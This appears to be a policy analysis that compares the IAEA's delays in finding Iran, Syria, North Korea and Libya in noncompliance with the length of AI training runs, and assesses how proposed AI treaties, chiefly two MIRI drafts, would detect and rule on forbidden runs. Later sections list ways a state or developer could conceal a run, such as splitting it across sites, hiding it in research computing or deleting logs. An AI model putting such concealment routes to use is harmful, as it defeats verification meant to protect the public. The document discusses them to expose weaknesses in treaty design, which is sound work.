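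The agency thus lost track of Iran's enriched uranium as well as the old traces. Just before the first attacks, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, a short step from the roughly 90 percent needed for weapons. If Iran enriched it further, that would be enough for ten weapons by an IAEA yardstick, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). The agency believes more than 200 kilograms of it remain at one site but has not been able to check.

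### Five postponements

On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* adds that the remaining member did not vote because it was behind on its payments.

The sponsors' joint statement, the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), called the report a "mandatory obligation" and acknowledged that in June 2025 the Board had "deferred its statutory reporting obligation". It then listed four later meetings at which the Board had again not reported, in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. In June 2026 the Board adopted a resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that recalled the finding but said only that the Board "will stand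 ready" to address the report.

Their stated reason was that Iran should have "additional time to choose a different path". The June 2025 resolution had supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States, and a report to the Council might have disrupted them.

In the statement, the sponsors credited the Board with this patience, but it was largely their own. They had written the postponement into their June 2025 draft, and they could have proposed a report at any later meeting. They probably had the votes to pass one. JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025) gives the vote on their November 2025 resolution as 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions. So the governments that most wanted to hold Iran to account chose this delay, and Russia and China did not force it on them.

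The sponsors concluded, correctly, that the extra time had not improved Iran's cooperation. But this is weak evidence of whether postponing a report can work in peacetime, because Israel started bombing Iran the day after the Board had offered its "final opportunity". The United States, one of the governments making the offer, joined nine days later. In February 2026 Grossi attended two rounds of indirect talks between the United States and Iran, and the second attack came two days after the second round.

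The delay probably made little difference at the Security Council, because UN sanctions on Iran had already returned in September 2025 by another route and Grossi was sending his reports to the Council as well as to the Board. The delay may have done more harm to the rule that the Board must report a noncompliant state. The sponsors now agree with Carlson that the rule is mandatory, and EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, likewise called the report "a procedural step that is required under the IAEA Statute". Yet the same governments put off the report from meeting to meeting for 454 days, and a future Board can cite that as a precedent.

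### Iran's objections

Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said there was no basis for a report "because Iran has not been in non-compliance". According to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), he argued that the supposed violations resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, accused the two countries of disrupting inspections by force and then using the disruption as a pretext.

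This argument does not work against the June 2025 finding, because the Board made it before the attacks and based it on conduct since 2019. It has more force against the Board's June 2026 resolution, which also went to the Council and deals largely with the uranium that inspectors had been unable to check since the bombing. The two complaints are easy to confuse, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) does so when it dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites.

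Iran also argues that it is not to blame for the loss of access. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". Iran also says that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. Grossi maintains that Iran may not suspend the agreement under any circumstances.

The attacks caused the first interruption, when the agency withdrew its inspectors, but they explain less of what followed. The strikes of June 2025 left thirteen of Iran's declared facilities untouched, yet in the three months before Grossi's report of June 2026, the only ones inspectors entered were the units at Bushehr. The Bushehr site had come under attack that spring, so danger alone does not explain where Iran let inspectors go. Still, a government at war has an obvious reason to keep the location of its most valuable uranium secret, especially when the agency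 would report what it found to a Board on which one of the attackers sits.

Iran, Russia and China also declared jointly that the decision to report "lacks a legal basis". This is the weakest of the objections, because the Statute requires the report. A complaint about how long the Board took to report would have a stronger legal basis.

### What a finding may set off

Israel began bombing Iran a day after the finding, but it must have been preparing the operation before the Board voted, since no government prepares strikes on several nuclear sites overnight. UN Geneva's (2025) news story on the vote already referred to an impending Israeli attack. The finding may have influenced the choice of day or the public case for the attack. Alvira mentions reports that Israel timed its strikes to the resolution and used it as a justification for war, but the dates alone cannot establish that.

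Even without proof of cause, though, a government that thinks a vote in Vienna could help someone justify a war has a reason to abstain or ask for more time. Goldschmidt noticed this fear among Board members in 2005, when they had Iraq in mind, and they now have a more recent example in June 2025. Alvira correctly stresses that a finding of noncompliance does not prove that a state has a secret weapons programme, but these governments worry that others will treat it as proof.

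The votes show little sign of this fear. The Board took only 12 days to make its finding in June 2025, when an attack already seemed likely. Support for resolutions on Iran rose from 19 votes in 2025 to 21 in June 2026 and 23 in September. But these later votes are a poor test of whether members felt this fear, because the Board's membership had partly changed and the war had already begun.

Firmer evidence supports the more ordinary worry that Iran would respond to a resolution by reducing access or speeding up enrichment. The dates and events below come from the Congressional Research Service.

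| What the Board did | What Iran did next |
|---|---|
| Reported Iran to the Security Council, 4 February 2006 | Announced two days later that it would stop applying the additional protocol |
| Called for urgent cooperation, 8 June 2022 | Had the agency remove the monitoring equipment it had installed under the 2015 deal |
| Ordered the assessment, 21 November 2024 | Announced the next day that it would start up many advanced centrifuges |
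| Found Iran in noncompliance, 12 June 2025 | Announced a new enrichment plant the same day |
| Asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, 20 November 2025 | Ended the Cairo agreement the same day |

Iran presented the steps of November 2024 and June 2025 as responses to the Board, and it blamed the end of the Cairo agreement on the return of UN sanctions and the resolution that followed. Governments could therefore expect a vote to make the inspectors' work harder. That gave them a reason to vote rarely, although it does not prove that any of them delayed a finding for that reason.

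### The Security Council's response

A substantive decision of the Security Council needs nine votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members. On 17 September 2026, eight days after the Board's report, an American proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran received 11 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it. According to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, Russia argued that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue in October 2025 and that the meeting therefore had no basis. China took the same position in a debate recorded in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*.

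The Council discussed the Board's report on 27 October. Grossi urged Iran to grant access "without any further delay", but observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because of the two vetoes, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (Al-Monitor, 2026). In November, Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The only inspections that quarter were at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026).

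The Council's record in the other contested cases suggests that a faster Board would not have made much difference.

| Case | From the finding to the report | From the report to the Council's first binding measure |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | 0 days | 13 and a half years |
| Iran, 2005 | 133 days | Under six months |
| Syria, 2011 | 0 days | None before the Board closed the case in 2026 |
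| Iran, 2025 | 454 days | No new measure by November 2026 |

The Council responded fastest in a case that the Board had held back for months, and slowly or not at all in the two that the Board reported immediately. Four cases are too few to suggest that waiting helps. Iran's case in 2006 differed from the others in that Russia and China let the Council act.

In May 1993 the Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the NPT. It then adopted no resolution condemning North Korea for well over a decade, even after the country announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. Five days later the Council imposed its first sanctions, including an arms embargo, an asset freeze and a travel ban. Goldschmidt, who tells this history, considers them "much too mild" and much too late. He mainly blames China, which feared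 that harsh sanctions could bring down the North Korean government, send refugees across the border and leave a united Korea allied with the United States.

Those years brought some progress. In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to suspend its withdrawal and freeze several sensitive facilities, and the freeze lasted until the agreement broke down after October 2002. But the two governments had negotiated the agreement themselves, and the Council had no binding measure in place when it collapsed.

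The Council never acted on the Board's report on Syria. Russia and China, which had opposed the finding, could each have vetoed a resolution.

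## How these delays compare with the length of an AI training run

Iran had been working on centrifuges for 18 years when the secretariat reported its breaches in November 2003. The Board then took 684 days to find Iran in noncompliance, about a tenth as long as the programme had already run. Leading AI developers seem to finish a training run in three or four months. If an AI agency took 684 days to decide, a developer could complete the forbidden model and several successors before it ruled.

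### What a training run produces

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random. During pretraining, usually the longest stage of training, a program runs the model on a very large collection of text and other data, measures how badly it predicts each next piece, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the intelligence of modern AI comes from this process and that most other techniques only make use of it.

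The later stages use smaller amounts of selected data. Mid-training strengthens particular skills, long-context training lets the model handle longer documents, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives figures for each stage of a small model:

| Stage | Time | Share of all the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 23 days | 97% |
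| Long-context training | about 20 hours | 0.5% |
| Mid-training | 7 days | 2% |
| Post-training | about 10 days | 0.6% |

The later stages used about 3% of the computation but took 18 of the 41 days, if they ran one after another. An agency that discovered such a run at the end of pretraining would still have had a couple of weeks before the model was finished. But leading developers may divide their computing quite differently, and the weights from pretraining are already the most expensive part of the model.

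Those weights are a file that anyone with access can copy, so a breach is harder to undo than most nuclear breaches. Libya could hand over its equipment, and inspectors in Syria could find and measure 73 tonnes of uranium metal 19 years after the air strike. If a state surrendered one copy of the weights and promised that it had deleted the others, inspectors would have no comparable way to check.

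Stopping a run early does not fully solve this problem. Developers save the weights at intervals so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. A developer ordered to stop on day 80 of a 90-day run would therefore have a nearly finished model, which it could move to other computers and complete. It would also have learned what works. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, points out that most of the computing behind a leading model goes into exploration, so repeating a known result takes a fraction of the original computing.

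Using a model on a large scale takes many chips, so even after someone has obtained a forbidden model's weights, governments could still limit its use by controlling large data centres. But others might soon be able to match the model. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

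### How long a run lasts

Developers seldom publish the length of their largest runs, so the figures for 2026 are estimates. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train on about 25,000 chips, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An Epoch AI researcher wrote in a comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* that large runs often took up to 90 days, and gave Meta's Llama 3 as an example. In the LessWrong forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) put the usual outside estimate for the largest runs at three to four months.

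Runs may have become longer than that. Epoch AI estimated from 38 models that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expected the growth to stop at about 8.6 months, around May 2027, because longer runs would not make economic sense. If the trend has held, the largest runs already last about seven and a half months, twice gw's figure. gw's shorter estimate seems more likely for now. According to gw, OpenAI produced two successive base models in 2026 only five or six months apart, so seven-month runs would probably have had to overlap. But gw was partly guessing which models shared the same pretraining.

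The limit of 8.6 months assumes that a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and cannot change its chips or methods once the run has begun. Starting earlier gives the developer more computing time but commits it to older chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, for a combined improvement of 4.05-fold. A run of L years then achieves an amount of training proportional to L ÷ 4.05^L, which is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.715 years (8.6 months).

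Faster progress would shorten the best length for a training run. If methods improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the same formula would give a best length of 5.7 months. An agency would then have less time to interrupt each run, while each run would add more capability. There is some evidence that runs have been adding more. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting the company's own code had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding years. gw thinks OpenAI may have fixed old problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would make the faster pace less likely to continue, but the resulting models would be just as capable.

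### When a finding could interrupt a run

If the breach begins on the first day of training, an agency built like the IAEA can interrupt it only if:

*information time + investigation time + decision time + transmission time + response time < length of the run*

The agency would have less time if a run began lawfully and broke the rules only when it exceeded a limit on computing. If that happened on day 60 of a 90-day run, all five stages would have to fit into the remaining 30 days.

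The table divides the nuclear delays by four possible run lengths: 90 days (an illustrative figure), four months (the top of gw's estimate), 8.6 months (Epoch AI's limit), and one year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats runs much longer than a year as unlikely.

| Delay | 90-day runs | 120-day runs | 262-day runs | 365-day runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
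| Syria, from the air strike to the finding (1,372 days) | 15.2 | 11.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Iran, from the November 2003 report to the finding (684 days) | 7.6 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Iran, from the June 2025 finding to the report to the Security Council (454 days) | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| North Korea, from the first inspections to the finding (up to 311 days) | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Libya, from the confession to the finding (about 84 days) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

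Even a year-long training run would have ended long before the IAEA found Iran or Syria in noncompliance, so the result for those two cases hardly depends on which estimate of run length is right. North Korea's case was the quickest in which the state resisted and had not just lost a war, and only the longest run would have lasted until the finding. Libya's case took six days less than a 90-day run, but Libya had confessed. The Board's 12 days in June 2025 were only about an eighth of a 90-day run, but they followed about six years of investigation.

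Even the fastest steps from the nuclear cases, combined, would be too slow for all but the longest training runs. The secretariat took about seven weeks to investigate Romania, and the Board decided in a day and has often reported to the Security Council at once. The Council's fastest binding measure in a contested case, on Iran in 2006, took almost six months. These steps add up to about seven and a half months, not counting the time the agency would take to learn of the run. Only a run near Epoch AI's limit on run length would still be going, and the agency would have to learn of it within about five weeks of its start. The state would also have to obey the Council's order, which Iran mostly did not do.

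An AI training run could finish before an agency's next regular meeting. If an agency with the IAEA's calendar received a report just after its November meeting, it would wait a little more than three months for the next one. For a report that arrived on a random day, the average wait would be about six weeks, nearly half of a 90-day run. The IAEA's Board can avoid this delay by calling a special meeting, so an AI agency with the same rule would face it only if its members chose to wait.

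### The proposed waiting period between models

The time after a training run also matters, because a finished model can help build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, outlines American legislation that would slow this process. He proposes that a company that trains a significantly more capable model should have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

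The Board took 684 days on Iran, which is more than eleven waiting periods of 60 days or more than seven of 90. The 454 days before the 2026 report equal more than seven periods of 60 days or just over five of 90. An agency has more time if the training run is counted as well, since a 90-day run followed by a 90-day wait gives it 180 days before the model is allowed to help with its successor. That would have been enough for Libya's case but not for North Korea's.

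A company that broke the waiting period would be harder to catch than one that trained a forbidden model, because it would only have to let its researchers use a model it already had, on computers that were already running. Satellite images would show nothing new. The agency would probably depend on evaluators inside the company or on employees who reported the breach, and the behaviour would become lawful when the wait expired. The company would gain a head start of at most 60 to 90 days. Amodei considers even six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

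Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Board took slightly less time than that to decide on Iran in June 2025 (12 days) and slightly more to decide on Syria (16 days). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too short to matter. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is less dismissive. His modelling suggests that a 14-day wait, applied throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, though the uncertainty is large.

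Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Using the same modelling, Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the modelling slightly underestimates the effect. This complicates the comparison with training runs, because if the estimate is roughly right, an agency that interrupted a single run but let the research continue would gain very little time.

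### Data centres may give earlier warning

An agency could more easily interrupt a forbidden training run if the breach began before the training did. Secretly building a data centre for the run takes time, and the agency could use that time if the rules required the state to declare the site at the start. The IAEA's modified Code 3.1 sets a similar requirement for nuclear plants.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) says that the large American sites it tracks take 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, about as much as a million American homes use. Some of those dates were projections. Epoch AI's newer *AI data centers* says that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. xAI reportedly built Colossus 1 in 122 days, after hearing that it would take two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you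 need to know about AI data centers*.

Two years of construction followed by a 90-day run would take about 820 days. The 684 days the Board took on Iran would fit within that period, but the 1,137 days from the first public information to the finding would not. If the site were built as fast as Colossus 1, the total would be 212 days, which is shorter than even North Korea's case took.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. Their chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment has to be outside, where satellites can see it. Low-resolution images are available about every three days, weather permitting. Epoch AI assumes that a site takes about 150 days to start operating after its roof is finished, so an agency that noticed the finished roof would have about five months before training could begin, which is longer than many runs. The Syrian reactor was also visible on satellite images,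 but Syria had disguised its shape. A data centre would be difficult to disguise because it cannot work without its cooling equipment.

This warning applies only to the first forbidden run at a new site. Once a data centre is operating, its owner can begin another run without building anything, and the time available shrinks to the length of that run. Most large data centres also have lawful uses, so an agency could use an image of one to decide where to look, but not to establish a breach.

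### Training in several places or inside permitted computing

A developer could avoid building an obvious new site by splitting a training run across several sites. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters of computers. Splitting a run makes failures more likely. Epoch AI expected most developers to keep training in one place for the next couple of years because single sites were growing fast enough. But that forecast was for companies with no reason to hide, and a government that wanted to escape inspection might accept a slower and less reliable run.

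The smaller sites would be hard to track. The 86 sites that Epoch AI covers have only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. Epoch AI may not know who uses the computers even at a site it has analysed perfectly, because some rental agreements are secret.

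Hiding a run inside a declared data centre might be easier still. xAI trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI put the capacity of the company's Colossus 2 data centre at the equivalent of 1.4 million. Repeating the Grok 4 run would use about 7% of that capacity. Electricity readings would not distinguish the run from the other work that would otherwise keep those chips busy.

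Research computing could also hide a forbidden training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A developer that divided its spending this way could present a forbidden run as a set of experiments. Inspectors would need records of what the chips had computed, which the developer would control. Iraq hid its weapons programme in a similar way before 1991.

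### Penalties after the run and action by national authorities

A finding that comes too late to stop a run could still discourage the next one. Criminal law usually works this way, by punishing people after the crime. The threat of losing access to new chips might be especially effective. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled about every seven months. A developer cut off from new chips for 684 days would miss about three doublings, so it could fall far behind even if it kept the forbidden model.

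The Security Council's slow response to North Korea and its inaction over Syria give a government considering a breach less to fear. Delay also weakens deterrence in AI because a forbidden model may improve its owner's position before any penalty arrives. gw estimates an interval of five or six months between OpenAI's two base models. At that pace, a developer could produce about four new generations in 684 days. If the first model had helped build the others, taking it away would not remove the advantage.

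Evidence could also disappear faster than in a nuclear case. Inspectors could still find uranium particles in Syria after 16 years, but a developer can delete its training logs within hours. Electricity bills and satellite images would remain, but they could not show which model the chips had trained. A later investigation would depend heavily on witnesses, or on someone obtaining the model's weights.

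The best reason to think that a response need not wait for an international finding is that national authorities can enter a data centre in their own country and could stop a run without a vote by foreign governments. Amodei wants the American government to be able to block training that presents an unacceptable risk. He also wants every frontier company to host evaluators with roughly the access an employee has, and says Anthropic has begun working with some such evaluators. An evaluator who could see the computing schedule might cut the time it takes to get information from years to days.

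The national route would still involve delay. Amodei would make blocking decisions subject to "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret judgments, and a company could use that process to contest the evidence. Lifland supports the power to block but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature. A regulator could start with a short suspension while it examined the evidence. If the suspension proved mistaken, the developer would have lost time but could resume from its saved weights.

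A national authority would help most in a case like South Korea's, where the government said its scientists had experimented without its knowledge, and much less in a case like Iran's or Syria's, where the government itself was hiding the programme. If a government trained a forbidden model or protected the company that did, its regulator would have no reason to intervene, and the international agency would again have to act before the run ended.

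## What proposals for an AI agency say about finding a breach

The most detailed draft treaty on advanced AI would give an accused government five days to explain a suspected training run and 24 hours to open a site to inspectors. It sets no deadline for the governments that would have to order the inspection and rule on the result. The IAEA's Statute also sets no deadline for the Board to rule, and the Board took 684 days to do so in Iran's case.

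### From a call for an agency to draft treaties

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They wanted it to have authority to inspect systems and require audits. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea of such an organisation the same year, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

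*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and co-authors, 2023) described four kinds of institution, one of which would set standards and might monitor whether states met them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and co-authors, 2023) proposed that an international body certify how whole countries regulate AI, and that other states restrict trade with countries that failed. Both papers focused on what kind of institution to build and left the procedure for ruling on a suspected breach to later drafting. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* went further by offering treaty language for a moratorium, but it left the agency that would enforce the treaty to later negotiations.

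*A Narrow Path* is a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* describes the plan's first phase as a moratorium on the most powerful models. The second phase would create international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing the controls. The plan's executive summary does not discuss who would rule on a breach.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and recommended a "conditional" treaty. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, states would pause AI when AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, determine that the risks have become unacceptable. That could avoid a long diplomatic argument over whether to pause. But the institutes would be judging how dangerous AI is, and someone would still have to rule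 on whether a particular state had kept training after the pause began.

In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group released a *Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks*. According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture*, the compact starts from the idea that regulators usually learn from failures, but some AI failures may be too serious to allow a second attempt. If so, finding a breach after the failure is much less useful than it is in most fields.

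### The two MIRI drafts

The two fullest proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The earlier one, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and would create an International Superintelligence Agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) revised that draft and replaced the agency with a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) still presents the November version as its example of such an agreement.

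Both drafts would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform. That is about a third of what DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took to train. Governments would also have to declare every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and open it to monitoring.

These numerical limits would settle much of what the IAEA's members still argue about. A run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations breaks the rule whether or not anyone thinks the breach is serious, so a council could not easily excuse it as the Board excused South Korea's small quantities. Under the drafts, unauthorised development above the limits also "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove intent, which Grossi said he could not judge in Syria's case.

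The drafts differ on runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Under the earlier draft, a government reports such a run in advance, and the run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. In the later draft, Scher and colleagues instead require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site before the run starts. A developer that trained without this approval would be in breach from the first day, just as a state that secretly builds a nuclear plant is in breach under the modified Code 3.1.

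The table compares how the IAEA and the two drafts handle a suspected breach.

| | IAEA | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The secretariat | The new agency's technical secretariat, with intelligence from member states | Member states, coordinated by a technical body; the United States and China also verify independently |
| Who decides | Board of 35 governments | Executive Council of 15 governments, including the Security Council's five permanent members | Executive Council, at first only the United States and China |
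| By what vote | Majority of those voting | Majority, with two-thirds of the members present | Consensus |
| Deadline for the decision | None | None specifically for a violation, though a 24-hour voting rule might apply | None |
| The suspect activity meanwhile | The Board can ask the state to stop, but cannot oblige it to | A government that discovers a forbidden run must halt it; the agency can pause runs it monitors | The same, and chips must be switched off if the technical body cannot verify their use; either council member can veto the body's decisions |

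The earlier draft requires the council to vote if it cannot reach consensus on a "matter of substance" within 24 hours. This could have been the most important timing rule in either text, since a finding of violation is surely a matter of substance. But the rule appears among the provisions for changing technical definitions and later refers to accepting "the changes", so a government that wanted to delay could argue that it does not cover findings. Scher and colleagues have no such rule, and it would not fit their council, which takes no action when its members fail to agree.

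### Tracing one suspected run

Suppose a member government learns of a suspicious data centre in another member state that has no seat on the council. Under the November 2025 draft, the government's complaint would go through these steps.

| Step | Longest time allowed |
|---|---|
| The accused government acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours |
| It explains what is happening at the site | 5 days |
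| The council agrees to a challenge inspection, if the explanation does not settle the matter | No limit |
| The accused government lets inspectors in | 24 hours |
| The inspectors do their work and report | No limit |
| The technical body compiles further evidence, if the council asks for it | No limit |
| The council rules on whether there was a violation | No limit |

The steps with time limits add up to six days if the five days allowed for an explanation run from the complaint, or seven and a half days if they run from the acknowledgement. Six days is about a fifteenth of a 90-day training run. A separate article allows a government to request an inspection immediately, which could save most of that time.

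The rest of the time depends on steps for which the draft sets no limit, so the council could take 684 days without breaking any rule. If the inspectors took seven weeks, as the IAEA did in Romania, and the council took 16 days in total, as the Board did over Syria, the ruling would come on day 71. It would stop a 90-day run only if the complaint came within the run's first 19 days. But Romania had asked for its inspection, and a government with something to hide would be slower.

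Scher and colleagues took their response deadline from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a clarification, and halved it because of the pace of AI. They call their timeline "aggressive" and hope it is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before acting on their own. But the procedure sets deadlines only for the accused government. Accused governments were slow in the nuclear cases too, but Scher and colleagues do not explain why they left the council without a deadline.

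The run could well continue in the meantime. A government that discovers a forbidden run must report and halt it, and only the technical body can let it resume. That would work if the government had not known about the run, but a government that is hiding one will deny that it exists. The technical body can order a pause when its monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behaviour, but it would not be monitoring an undeclared site.

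The rule on switching off chips is stronger. If the technical body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about how chips are being used, the chips "must be powered off", even if nobody has proved a breach, and inspectors check that they stay off. Paragraph 19 of the IAEA's model agreement has a similar threshold, that the agency is "not able to verify", but under the chip rule experts decide whether the threshold is met, and the shutdown comes before any ruling. The rule's main weaknesses are that the technical body has to know where the chips are, and that the United States or China could veto the decision.

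### Why the authors want governments to decide

Scher and colleagues argue, mainly on practical grounds, that the United States and China should be in charge because no AI agreement would work without them. They say that decision-making power in the agreement "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". The two countries do not trust each other, so each will want to use its own intelligence services and analysts to check compliance. Scher and colleagues also argue that the coalition can change its rules more quickly if fewer governments have to agree.

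The earlier draft's notes describe the choice as a trade-off. A central agency needs more trust, and governments may doubt that it would be independent of its most powerful members. World leaders may hesitate to give technical experts so much power, while the experts may not trust governments to resolve "thorny technical questions" or keep up with the technology. Both drafts therefore let the Director-General change some technical limits immediately in urgent cases, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Neither draft extends this emergency power to finding that a state has broken the rules.

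A council of two can act faster than the IAEA's Board when its members agree. They could order an inspection in an afternoon, without the months of lobbying that precede a vote among 35 governments. When they disagree, the council is slower than any board that votes, because neither member can be outvoted. The draft says that its council "emulates" the IAEA's Board. That was a fair description of the 15-member council in the earlier version, but a council of two that decides by consensus has little in common with the Board.

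On a council like this one, China's votes against the findings on North Korea, Syria and, in 2025, Iran would have blocked all three. The draft also does not exclude an accused member from the decision, so Iraq could have blocked the 1991 finding against itself under the same rule.

China might behave differently in an AI coalition that it had helped to found, especially if its leaders had come to fear superintelligence as much as the authors do. The draft assumes such fear, though the authors admit that neither government had it in 2025. Even so, if one of the two accused the other of a breach, which is the most important case for such an agreement, the formal procedure would probably stop at the request for an inspection.

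### Which causes of delay would remain

The drafts do more than the IAEA's rules to bring information in early. They would void contracts that stop employees from reporting violations, forbid retaliation and require member states to offer informants asylum. The first detailed public information on Iran came from an opposition group, so giving informants a safe way to report might well reveal a violation months sooner. A government that discovers a forbidden training run would also have to report it, "whether through the Party's own verification efforts or otherwise", which seems to include runs it learns about through spying. Israel and the United States had no such duty to report what they knew about Syria's reactor.

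That duty has no deadline, and another rule in the November draft could discourage governments from fulfilling it. The technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, and may not "filter or withhold" any of it. A government that reported a secret Chinese data centre would therefore be warning China. So would an informant, because the technical body would protect the informant's name but have to hand over the information. Before the strike on Syria, governments with evidence had a similar reason to keep it to themselves.

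Small clusters would also be hard to find in time. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. By their figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. On the same assumptions, 1,000 would need less than 12 days. A cluster that nobody can be sure of finding could therefore complete a forbidden run before inspectors arrived. But Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose, and a run just above it would produce a model well short of today's best. A run a hundred times larger would take the same 1,000 chips more than three years.

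Two Directors General avoided requesting a special inspection in Syria after it refused access. The November draft would make inspections of suspect sites much more routine by allowing up to 20 a year in each country. While the accused government prepares to open a site, officials from other member states may watch it and search people and vehicles leaving. This monitoring would have helped at Dair Alzour, but it would not stop someone inside a data centre from deleting files.

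The accused government would still have ways to delay. It has to approve the inspectors, although the technical body is supposed to keep lists of people approved in advance. It could also say that a site is sensitive, as Syria did. The draft covers military data centres but allows "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors" where national security is at stake, so a government could negotiate over how much access to give. If it refused access, the council would also have to decide whether the refusal was a violation, because refusals do not count as violations automatically.

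Both drafts keep a political board, which is one cause of delay. The numerical limits would give governments fewer excuses to wait, but the long delay over Iran came from a diplomatic bargain, not doubts about the facts. Washington and Beijing could make a similar bargain over AI, perhaps as part of a dispute about trade or Taiwan, and the draft would let them leave a complaint undecided for as long as the bargain lasted.

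**Great-power vetoes.** Vetoes affect the IAEA's cases only once they reach the Security Council. Under the earlier MIRI draft, no state could veto the decision, because the five permanent members would each have one vote out of 15. Under the November draft, a veto could come much sooner, because either of the council's two members could stop an inspection, overrule the technical body or prevent a finding. But once the two agreed, they would not need the Security Council, because their own council could require a state to give up its AI chips and could call for sanctions. That could remove the stage that took more than 13 years in North Korea's case.

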